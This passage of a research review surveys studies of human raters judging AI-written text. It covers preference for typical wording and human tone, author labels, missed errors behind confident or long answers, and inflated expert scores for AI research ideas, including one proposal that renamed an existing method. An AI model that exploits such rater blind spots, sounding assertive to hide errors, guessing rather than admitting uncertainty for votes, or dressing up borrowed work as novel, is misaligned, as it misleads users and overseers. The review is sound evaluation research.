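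Juzek and Ward then built 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length, one containing many of the boosted words and the other few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless participants. The raters chose the version with more boosted words 52.4% of the time. This preference is small, but it favours words that both human authors and the base model use less often. When the version with more boosted words included "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs, perhaps because they had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI. Other features of the sentences may have varied along with the vocabulary, and nobody measured how probable each abstract was as a whole, so the experiment is evidence against a typicality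 bias only for individual words.

Readers can also value surprise when it comes from the ideas. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured how improbable the abstracts of 8,005 conference papers were to language models that had not seen them in training. Reviewers gave slightly higher average ratings to the more surprising papers. The correlation was only about 0.03, or roughly 0.1% of the variation in ratings, but the surprising papers were also more likely to receive extremely high ratings and to win awards. Swapping words for synonyms changed the surprise scores little, so they seem to reflect what a paper proposes more than how it is phrased. In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited. Reviewing a whole paper is different from comparing two chatbot answers, and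 the same person could quite possibly like unusual ideas in familiar prose.

### Do people want AI to sound like a person?

On tone, the best evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues. Their measure of tone, HumT, is a logarithm:

HumT = log [ P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text) ]

They calculated the probabilities with GPT-2, an early language model, from only the first 300 characters of each text. To check the measure, they had four annotators judge whether texts sounded human-like. The annotators agreed well with one another, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average.

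HumT measures intimacy more than human-likeness in general. In language model outputs, it correlated at 0.87 with a similar score for social closeness and at −0.80 with one for the speaker's status. High-scoring texts tend to contain "I" and other personal pronouns, while low-scoring ones tend to have long words and analytical language.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, including five preference datasets. In all five, the preferred answers had a less human-like tone on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries compared more than 20 models, often on questions about values. Preferred answers there scored an average of 0.04 lower than rejected ones, which means they were about 4% less human-like, since HumT is a logarithm. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language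 models. Greetings were an exception, with preferred replies 3% *more* human-like, but this difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

A difference in averages doesn't show that tone caused the choice. Many of the rejected answers that Cheng and colleagues print have other faults. When one user asked how to make a piece of code run asynchronously, the rejected reply promised to help, while the preferred one explained how to do it. In another pair, the rejected reply gave the model's age as 30. Weak models may chat more and give less useful answers, in which case a rater who cared only about content would still reject the more human-like answers more often. Also, the labels in UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, came from GPT-4, not people.

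A better test is to change the tone of one model and have people compare the two versions. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer had the less human-like tone. Three people then judged each pair of answers to 500 prompts on which the new version sounded clearly less human than the original. The less human-like version won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the PRISM prompts the gap was wider, at 44% to 35%.

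Even the small lead may not be due to tone. The new version was trained on answers that people preferred, which are presumably better in other ways too. To separate the two influences, the researchers trained a control model on preferred answers chosen without regard to tone, but the people in the study never compared that model with the less human-like version.

The participants' comments explain why the overall effect is so small. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "engaging", while others found it too friendly. Those who chose the less human-like answers often said these were less wordy and more to the point. Several disliked expressions of feeling from a machine that cannot feel, and one objected to an AI implying that it was sorry. These complaints are separate, so a developer could make answers less wordy without making them less warm. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge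 that preferences may also depend on the setting, since other research finds that people favour empathetic language when they want emotional support.

### How readers decide that a person wrote something

People mostly don't recognise human authors, which is useful to know before asking whether they prefer them. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 online workers to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers were right 58% of the time with text from GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, with text from its successor, GPT-3.

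When Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 of the responses, they found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Some people took spelling mistakes as proof of a careless human, while others took them as proof of a crude machine. Three kinds of brief training raised accuracy to 55% at most.

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) identified the cues readers use to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read job, dating and holiday-rental profiles, some written by people and some by language models. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, and neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped much. They tended to think a person had written profiles that used "I" or mentioned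 family, although neither feature was significantly more common in the human-written ones. They took long words and unusual phrases as signs of AI, but these were more common in human writing. Nonsense and repetition were valid signs of AI, and readers who relied on those two cues alone could have reached 59% accuracy.

Because these mistakes were consistent, Jakesch and colleagues could exploit them by selecting AI-written profiles with the features readers associated with people. Readers judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

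Those experiments used models from before ChatGPT, whose default style readers later learned to recognise. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, collected relationship advice from 530 people and 530 pieces from GPT-4, and had 428 other people judge the source. With ordinary instructions, a randomly chosen human text looked more human than a randomly chosen GPT-4 text 83% of the time, counting ties as half. When the instructions stressed sounding human, the figure fell to 62%, because GPT-4's texts seemed much more human while people's texts were rated almost the same as before. Kleinberg and colleagues did not ask which advice was better, so the study shows only that a model's default style can reveal that a text is AI-generated, and that one line in a prompt can hide much of that style.

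### What an author's name does to a rating

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how beliefs about authorship affect judgements of writing. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They picked 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a one-line instruction. Then 556 people each read five pairs and chose the passage that better captured the style.

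Haverals and Martin divided the participants into three groups. One saw the passages without authors' names, another saw them with the correct names, and the third saw them with the names swapped, so that GPT-4's passages appeared under Queneau's name.

| What readers saw | How often they chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| No names | 55.3% |
| Correct names | 47.8% |
| Swapped names | 61.5% |

Readers who saw no author labels slightly preferred the machine-written passages. That preference disappeared when the labels were correct and grew when they were false. Both labelled groups read the same passages, so the labels must account for the 13.7-percentage-point difference between the groups.

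However, the labels "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" also named the writers, so readers may have been deferring to a published author and a professional translator. Haverals and Martin recognised the problem and repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only with AI models as the readers, so it is unknown how much plain labels would sway human readers. In addition, participants judged only how well a passage matched a named style, not whether it was good.

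### When the writing itself becomes more human-like

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, changed the text instead of the label. Writers with graduate degrees in creative writing and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old) wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The readers were 28 people with the same kind of degree and 516 college-educated members of the public, and none of them knew whether a person or a model had written a passage. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison.

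Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results mainly as odds ratios. Converted to percentages, they show how often readers chose the AI passage over the human one:

| Readers | AI passages from | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompting alone | 29% | 27% |
| General public | Prompting alone | 51% | 57% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned model | 74% | 58% |
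| General public | Fine-tuned model | 80% | 70% |

Trained writers strongly preferred human work to passages from AI models that had only been prompted, but the general public did not. When the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like, while the public's choices were much less closely related to the score.

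Part of the explanation is probably that the trained writers like human-sounding prose and fine-tuning produced it. Measurable quirks of style, above all the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and the trained writers' choices before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. But a model trained on all of an author's books has learned more than how to avoid clichés. It may have picked up the author's images, pacing and way of ending a scene, and anyone asked to judge an imitation of that author ought to reward those. The experiment therefore shows that readers can prefer AI text when it is very close to good human writing, but not that they would choose human-sounding text over equally good text that sounded like a machine.

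A smaller piece of evidence suggests that raters do not always judge text less favourably when it sounds like AI. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), people marked expressions in a set of passages as creative or not. They did not find passages that Pangram rated as likely AI systematically more or less creative than the rest.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training makes a model's text less human-like. If raters consistently rewarded resemblance to human writing, post-training on their preferences should have the opposite effect. The researchers had base models and their post-trained counterparts continue the openings of human-written texts in five genres, from scientific abstracts to fiction. For each word in a continuation, they looked up the longest run of words starting there that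 also occurs in a huge collection of public text from before 2023. In all five genres, these runs were longest on average in the original human continuations, shorter in the base models' and shortest in the post-trained models'.

AI detectors gave the same ordering. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The human texts have an unfair advantage on the overlap measure, since some of them may be in the collection, but that does not affect the comparison between base and post-trained models.

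These results are consistent with Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that post-training makes stories more predictable. A model can choose an unsurprising word at every step and still produce sequences that few people have written. Anand and colleagues did not separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the example answers used in instruction tuning, so those preferences may not explain the whole shift, but they were not strong enough to prevent it.

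### Where this leaves each meaning of "human-like"

The main effects are easier to compare on the leaderboard scale. The figures for tone count undecided comparisons as ties. The figures for the label are based on half the change in log-odds between correct and swapped names.

| Difference between two texts | Source | Favoured text wins | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more typical | Zhang and colleagues | 59% | 60–67 |
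| A named human author on the label | Haverals and Martin | 57% | 48 |
| More of the words that post-training boosts | Juzek and Ward | 52% | 17 |
| Less human-like tone | Cheng and colleagues | 52% | 14 (may be chance) |

It seems likely that raters favour typical, or highly probable, text when they see two answers as equally correct. The cause is less certain, since clarity, length and remaining differences in accuracy could each explain part of the effect. This is not a preference for human writing, because the most probable text is smoother than what people write.

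There is no good evidence that raters generally prefer a chatbot with a human tone. The large datasets suggest a slight preference for a less human tone, and the one direct comparison found no clear preference. Adding warmth to every answer might well lose a developer some votes.

Raters are more likely to prefer a passage attributed to a human author, at least a famous one. Without names, their preference between human and AI text depends on who they are and how good the AI text is. The effect of a name matters most in studies that compare AI with human professionals, where raters who guess the source may let that guess influence their scores.

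## Do ordinary raters notice errors behind a competent style?

Ordinary raters notice some errors behind a competent style but miss many. They are most likely to catch a mistake when it is glaring or when the correct answer is on the screen, and least likely when the answer sounds confident and checking it takes outside knowledge. Most of the experiments that separate style from substance date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that made far more mistakes than today's, so they are better evidence of how people read answers than of how often current chatbots are wrong.

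### Copying ChatGPT's style

Early in 2023, several teams trained small public models to imitate ChatGPT, and some reported that the copies were almost as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had shared online. On 255 new prompts, 71 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

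The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean the copy usually won, but it is still high for a model that knew much less. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31, while the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it. Imitation training didn't improve scores on tests of general knowledge or programming either, however much ChatGPT output the researchers added.

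The copies did pick up ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model used a list 13% of the time and the copy 81%, close to the 83% for ChatGPT when it answered the same prompts again. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

One of the paper's examples is a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training an AI system by rewarding good actions. REINFORCE adjusts the system's behaviour, called its policy, according to the rewards it collects, which vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Actor-critic methods add a critic, a component that estimates how good a situation is, which makes the training signal steadier. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly.

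The copy's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary that began with "Overall". But according to its first bullet point, REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. According to another, actor-critic methods learn the policy and the actor at the same time, though the actor is the policy. Anyone who has studied the subject would spot these mistakes quickly, but other readers would just see two tidy answers with the right vocabulary.

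Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise, or without much time, miss errors behind a competent style. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not count the errors in the answers that the workers compared, and the benchmarks may have tested knowledge that the 255 prompts did not require. The imitation models had also become much better than their base models at following instructions and staying on topic, which deserved a higher rating. The workers also responded to capability. Their ratings levelled off as the researchers added imitation data but rose with the size of the base model, and so did benchmark scores.

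These models copied the style of an AI assistant, so the study is directly relevant to competent style, but only indirectly to the idea that models mislead raters because they learned from human writing.

### Confidence and the errors people mark

To find out how many errors raters miss, somebody has to count the errors. Hosking and colleagues did this for the answers they produced with hidden instructions to be assertive, cautious, complex or simple. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then went carefully through a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rate. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

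| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. Crowd workers showed the opposite pattern, marking errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. They marked errors in cautious answers more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers less than a tenth as often.

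In this experiment, a confident tone seems to have hidden mistakes, but complex language, with its long words and technical terms, did not. The crowd marked about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer.

The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so their rates for cautious and assertive answers are based on roughly 7 and 15 wrong answers, respectively. The researchers could also tell from the wording which style they were reading. Several workers judged each answer and only the most common verdict counted, so an error that one worker spotted alone was usually left out of the crowd's total. Individual workers therefore probably noticed more errors than the table shows. But the same rule applied to every style, so it doesn't easily explain why the crowd did so much worse on assertive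 answers.

Another part of the study suggests how tone could affect a judgement of fact. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factually accurate than usual, yet the workers marked more factual errors in them. The workers seem to have formed an overall impression of an answer first and let it influence their view of its accuracy. A good impression may well have the opposite effect and make people overlook real errors.

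Overall quality ratings were also strongly correlated with assertiveness (0.68), though assertive answers may tend to be better. The correlation raises the possibility that training on ratings makes models more assertive than they should be. In a preliminary comparison by Hosking and colleagues, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive at the same level of rated quality than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. This is only weak evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways and two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere.

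Considering how confident an answer sounds is reasonable if confident answers are more likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely confident wording tracks accuracy in language models. In their experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

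The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models computed internally for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached readers through the explanations.

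Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose and fell with the wording. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's AUC improved for all three models. So readers can use expressions of confidence well, but they go wrong when a model sounds equally sure of its good and bad answers, as in the earlier worked example of polished answers.

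People also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may explain much of that. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50 to 63% correctly, and the participants had no way of knowing this. Participants' lack of knowledge can explain the low AUC, but their misjudgement of the models' average accuracy cannot, because AUC depends only on whether people ranked right answers above wrong ones. Participants who overruled a model on a multiple-choice question were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

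### Long and wrong against short and right

Length is an especially convenient feature of style to study because a researcher can halve an answer and keep it correct. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained planted factual errors, and some had spelling or grammatical mistakes like those of a person learning English. Each kind came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

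The major errors were not subtle. One answer to a question about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

Then 377 crowd workers compared the versions in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings:

| Version | About 100 words | About 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 |
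| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 |

Among the longer answers, correct ones outscored those with several major errors by 66 points, which means the correct answer would win about 59% of the time. Length had a larger effect. Correct answers that were twice as long outscored the shorter correct ones by 121 points, which gives them a 67% chance of winning. A long answer with several major errors would therefore beat a short, entirely correct one about 58% of the time.

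Wu and Aji also report that judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers with bad grammar, but the crowd's ratings hardly support this. Long answers with major factual errors scored 10 points more than those with grammatical mistakes and 16 points less than those with spelling mistakes. With gaps this small, either answer in a pair would be preferred about half the time. It is fairer to say that the crowd treated major factual errors and poor English as about equally bad.

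Some of these workers may not have been reading closely. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but they agreed with a group of expert raters only slightly more often than chance. Careless clicking pulls every rating toward the starting value of 1,000, so the small penalty for factual errors does not by itself prove that style kept workers from noticing them. But carelessness would also shrink the effect of length, and that effect was larger. Workers could judge length at a glance, but they had to read a sentence and think about it to notice a factual error.

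Crowd workers did not reliably mark faulty answers down on accuracy, even when Wu and Aji had them judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, with an Elo rating for each. On accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955, which is practically a tie. Wu and Aji separated the ratings to test whether the preference for longer answers was a matter of taste, since extra detail is often useful and they counted it as a merit. Workers who noticed the errors but valued length more should still have marked the faulty answers down on accuracy. Separate ratings made GPT-4 a noticeably better judge of accuracy but did not significantly help the crowd workers.

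Steyvers and colleagues found much the same with explanations. Their long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and their short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People grew more confident with each increase in length, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though they had more reasoning to check. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons.

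### Votes in real conversations

Visitors to Arena ask their own questions, and may care more about the answers than crowd workers who are paid a few cents each to judge answers to other people's questions. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined which properties won votes in more than 5,000 pairs of answers from the site's early logs. They used GPT-4-Turbo to assess each answer on 29 properties, including friendliness, formatting, relevance and freedom from minor, moderate or severe errors. They measured length by word count.

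For each property, φ is +1 if answer A does better, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Li and colleagues then estimated a weight α for each property in the formula

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)))

If two answers differ on only one property, the other terms in the sum are zero, and the answer that is better on that property wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−α)). A probability of 50% means that voters don't care about the property.

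| Advantage over the other answer | Chance of winning a human vote |
|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 63% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49% |

Averaged over different kinds of request, making fewer severe errors is worth about 90 points on a leaderboard scale, more than any effect of typicality, tone or authorship described earlier. Voters do notice when an answer is badly wrong, but lesser errors have almost no effect on a model's score.

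How much errors mattered also depended on the request. For knowledge questions, avoiding severe errors helped an answer most, followed by length. For advice, rich information, length and good formatting helped most, and avoiding errors was not in the top three. Voters clearly disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that refusals lowered ratings more than factual errors did. A developer who wanted votes would do better to have a model attempt an answer than say it didn't know.

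Li and colleagues probably underestimate how much people care about errors, because they used GPT-4-Turbo to label the errors, and wrong labels weaken the measured link between errors and votes. When four of them checked the errors it had detected, they agreed with 85%. Using GPT-4-Turbo's labels also makes it look good as a judge. It chose the answer with fewer severe errors 76% of the time, but this figure counts only errors it could detect.

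Hu (2023), in *DecipherPref*, also found that people penalise false statements. The qualities people liked most varied by task, but those they liked least were fairly constant and included invented facts, excessive brevity and straying off topic.

### Medical advice

Ordinary raters seldom know the answers to health questions and may act on what they read. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged 56% of the model's answers to be of high accuracy and 44% to be of low accuracy.

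The researchers drew 30 answers from each of these groups and 30 from the doctors, and showed a random selection to people without medical expertise. When readers didn't know the source, they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be likely to follow the advice, some of which was potentially harmful.

In a separate experiment, 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right 50 to 53% of the time, no better than chance. They rated both accurate and inaccurate AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, at about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.3. The AI and doctors' answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula, so the advantage may have come from tidier writing. Several of the doctors' replies look hastily typed.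 One, on how to tape a footballer's fingers, is full of misspellings and has an unclosed bracket.

The AI often sounded competent without sounding assertive. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the tube used to treat it. The AI replied that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A patient could easily read that as a careful professional opinion.

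Shekar and colleagues compared existing answers without changing their style, so we cannot tell from their study how much of the trust was due to style. The "low accuracy" group also included answers that three physicians judged "maybe" accurate and the fourth judged accurate, so some of these answers may have been incomplete or vague rather than false. The physicians did not assess the doctors' answers in the same way, so we don't know how good the answers used for comparison were. Still, the study shows that people without medical training gave decent marks to many answers that physicians had doubts about.

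### When presentation breaks a tie

Presentation sometimes decides a comparison even when no one has missed an error. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, studied wording that subtly demeans disabled people, for example by treating an everyday task as an achievement. They had 110 disabled people mark such wording in short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. The researchers used these responses to assemble a human set of annotations for each story. GPT-4o produced another set, and more than 100 other disabled people compared the two.

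These participants agreed equally with the human and AI annotations but significantly preferred the AI's, citing its consistent narrative and accessible style. If agreement is a fair measure of substance here, the annotations were equal in substance and participants preferred the better-presented ones.

Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, though, which is hard to define for this task. In one story, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her coffee fills the room, and 33% of participants considered the sentence ableist. Without an answer key, equal agreement is about the best evidence a study can have of equal substance.

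The human annotations were also at a disadvantage in style. They combined the work of 15 to 18 people per story, who had to keep each explanation under 300 characters, use the neutral tone of a spell checker and leave out personal anecdotes. A single writer with more freedom might have done better. Participants still valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human annotations, so the AI's style did not make them overlook these strengths.

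### When raters catch the mistakes

People can be good at finding errors if the task gives them something to check against. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a number that participants were told an AI had extracted from it, and they had to decide whether the number was correct. In fact, the researchers had chosen the numbers themselves and planted several kinds of error.

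Participants caught 82% of errors in which two digits were wrong or the number was otherwise mistyped, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

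The figures had no prose around them, so a competent style cannot have caused the missed errors. Difficulty alone produced a gap of about 50 percentage points. This affects how to read the other experiments, because raters would miss some of the errors in a polished answer even if it were written plainly. If a newer model stops making obvious slips and its remaining errors take understanding to spot, raters will catch a smaller share of its errors even if its style never changes. Training on ratings could also push models toward errors that are harder to see.

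Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a bonus of 75 pence, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The offer did not improve accuracy. The bonus was small and most people could expect not to get it, so a larger or more certain reward might work better, though it wouldn't help people who don't understand the rules.

The raw correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and the experimental conditions, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also raised more false alarms. Having to correct errors seems to discourage people from reporting them. Participants who had to type in the right figure for each one they rejected made fewer rejections, both right and wrong, and their overall accuracy was about the same as that of other participants.

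Attitude to AI mattered more than either. People who had expressed doubts about AI and automation in a survey a week earlier caught more of the errors than people who favoured them. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong did as well on the remaining seven as those whose first three were all right. Nobody told participants which figures had been wrong, so they may not have realised how unreliable the supposed AI was.

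People who have access to a search engine may not use it. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to look facts up, and paid them 60 pence to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Since the median pay was more than £13 an hour, a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is enough time to read both answers and form an impression, but not to look up every claim in a confident product description.

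## Do expert reviewers escape the bias?

Experts catch many errors that ordinary raters miss, but they can still overrate an output whose faults show only when someone uses it or compares it with other sources. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study doubted many answers that other readers trusted, but they already knew the relevant medicine. Even an expert reviewing a new research idea can't know whether it will work, so they have to judge how promising the proposal looks.

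### Research ideas before and after testing

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' ratings of research ideas with experts' ratings of the results after other researchers carried the ideas out. The ideas came from their earlier study, in which 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote proposals for new ways of prompting language models. A panel of 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which were the AI's, and judged the AI's ideas more novel than the humans'.

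In the second study, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI, to 43 researchers. Each had three months to carry out the idea and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 researchers from much the same population as the first panel reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the AI.

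These are the average scores out of 10 for the 43 ideas. The "effectiveness" score was a prediction before testing and a judgement of the results afterwards.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

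The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before testing and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. However, none of the final differences was statistically significant when each project had one average score. Some become significant if every review counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent. It is therefore safer to conclude that testing eliminated the AI's lead than that the human ideas were better in the end.

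The first panel's predictions of effectiveness also correlated only weakly with the ideas' actual effectiveness, at 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. Both figures are imprecise because there were few ideas, and the data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5 for the AI's ideas.

### Why the AI's ideas fell further

Smoother prose is unlikely to be the main reason, because in the first study a language model rewrote all the proposals in a common style before the panel saw them. But plenty of detail and the right vocabulary are also part of a competent style, and they could survive rewriting. The AI's ideas had titles such as "Neuro-Symbolic Vernacular Parsing" and "Empathetic Cascading Networks". One involved an experiment on a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information the experiment needed. Reviewers would have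 had to look up the datasets to notice these problems. Nobody measured how much such details raised the scores, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Si and colleagues put more weight on the difference in what the two panels could consider. Many members of the first panel scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. The second panel knew whether the experiments had succeeded, and its members also complained about missing comparisons with existing methods, badly chosen measurements and high computing costs, which the first panel had rarely mentioned. However, the first panel presumably gave human ideas the same benefit of the doubt, and the effectiveness scores for those ideas barely changed, so the AI's proposals must have needed it more.

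The AI was also worse at planning work that could be done in three months on a modest budget. Six of its ideas called for human evaluation, but the researchers who carried them out switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. A reviewer on the first panel had praised one of the planned evaluations, a study with native speakers, as a possible major contribution. Excluding all six ideas from the analysis barely changed the gap.

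Careless execution doesn't seem to explain it either. Researchers spent less time on the AI's ideas (94 hours, compared with 113), but the second panel found the two sets of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals and gave their code the same average rating.

How the AI's ideas were selected may also have contributed. According to *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), the system generated about 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates to leave around 200, expanded those into full proposals and ran a tournament between them. Unless the judge can see the proposals' true merit, the winners tend to be ones that look better than they are. Human researchers can also discard weak ideas, but few would start with as many.

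Whatever the causes, the second panel had no obvious advantage in expertise over the first. But it had results to look at, and human researchers had written the papers in both groups, so the AI's own writing could no longer directly affect the panel's scores.

### Old methods under new names

Knowledge of a field should help reviewers recognise borrowed ideas, but they may miss them if they aren't looking. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals they generated with Si and colleagues' system, four example proposals published in the first ideation study, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, which automates whole research projects.

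The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the suspected sources' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. The authors confirmed the scores for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where the authors could not be reached.

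One of the published examples was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an AI-generated proposal for estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper step by step, as the paper's authors confirmed. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The reviewers in the first ideation study had not noticed the match. This is close to a pure case of style bias among experts, because new wording made an existing method look original.

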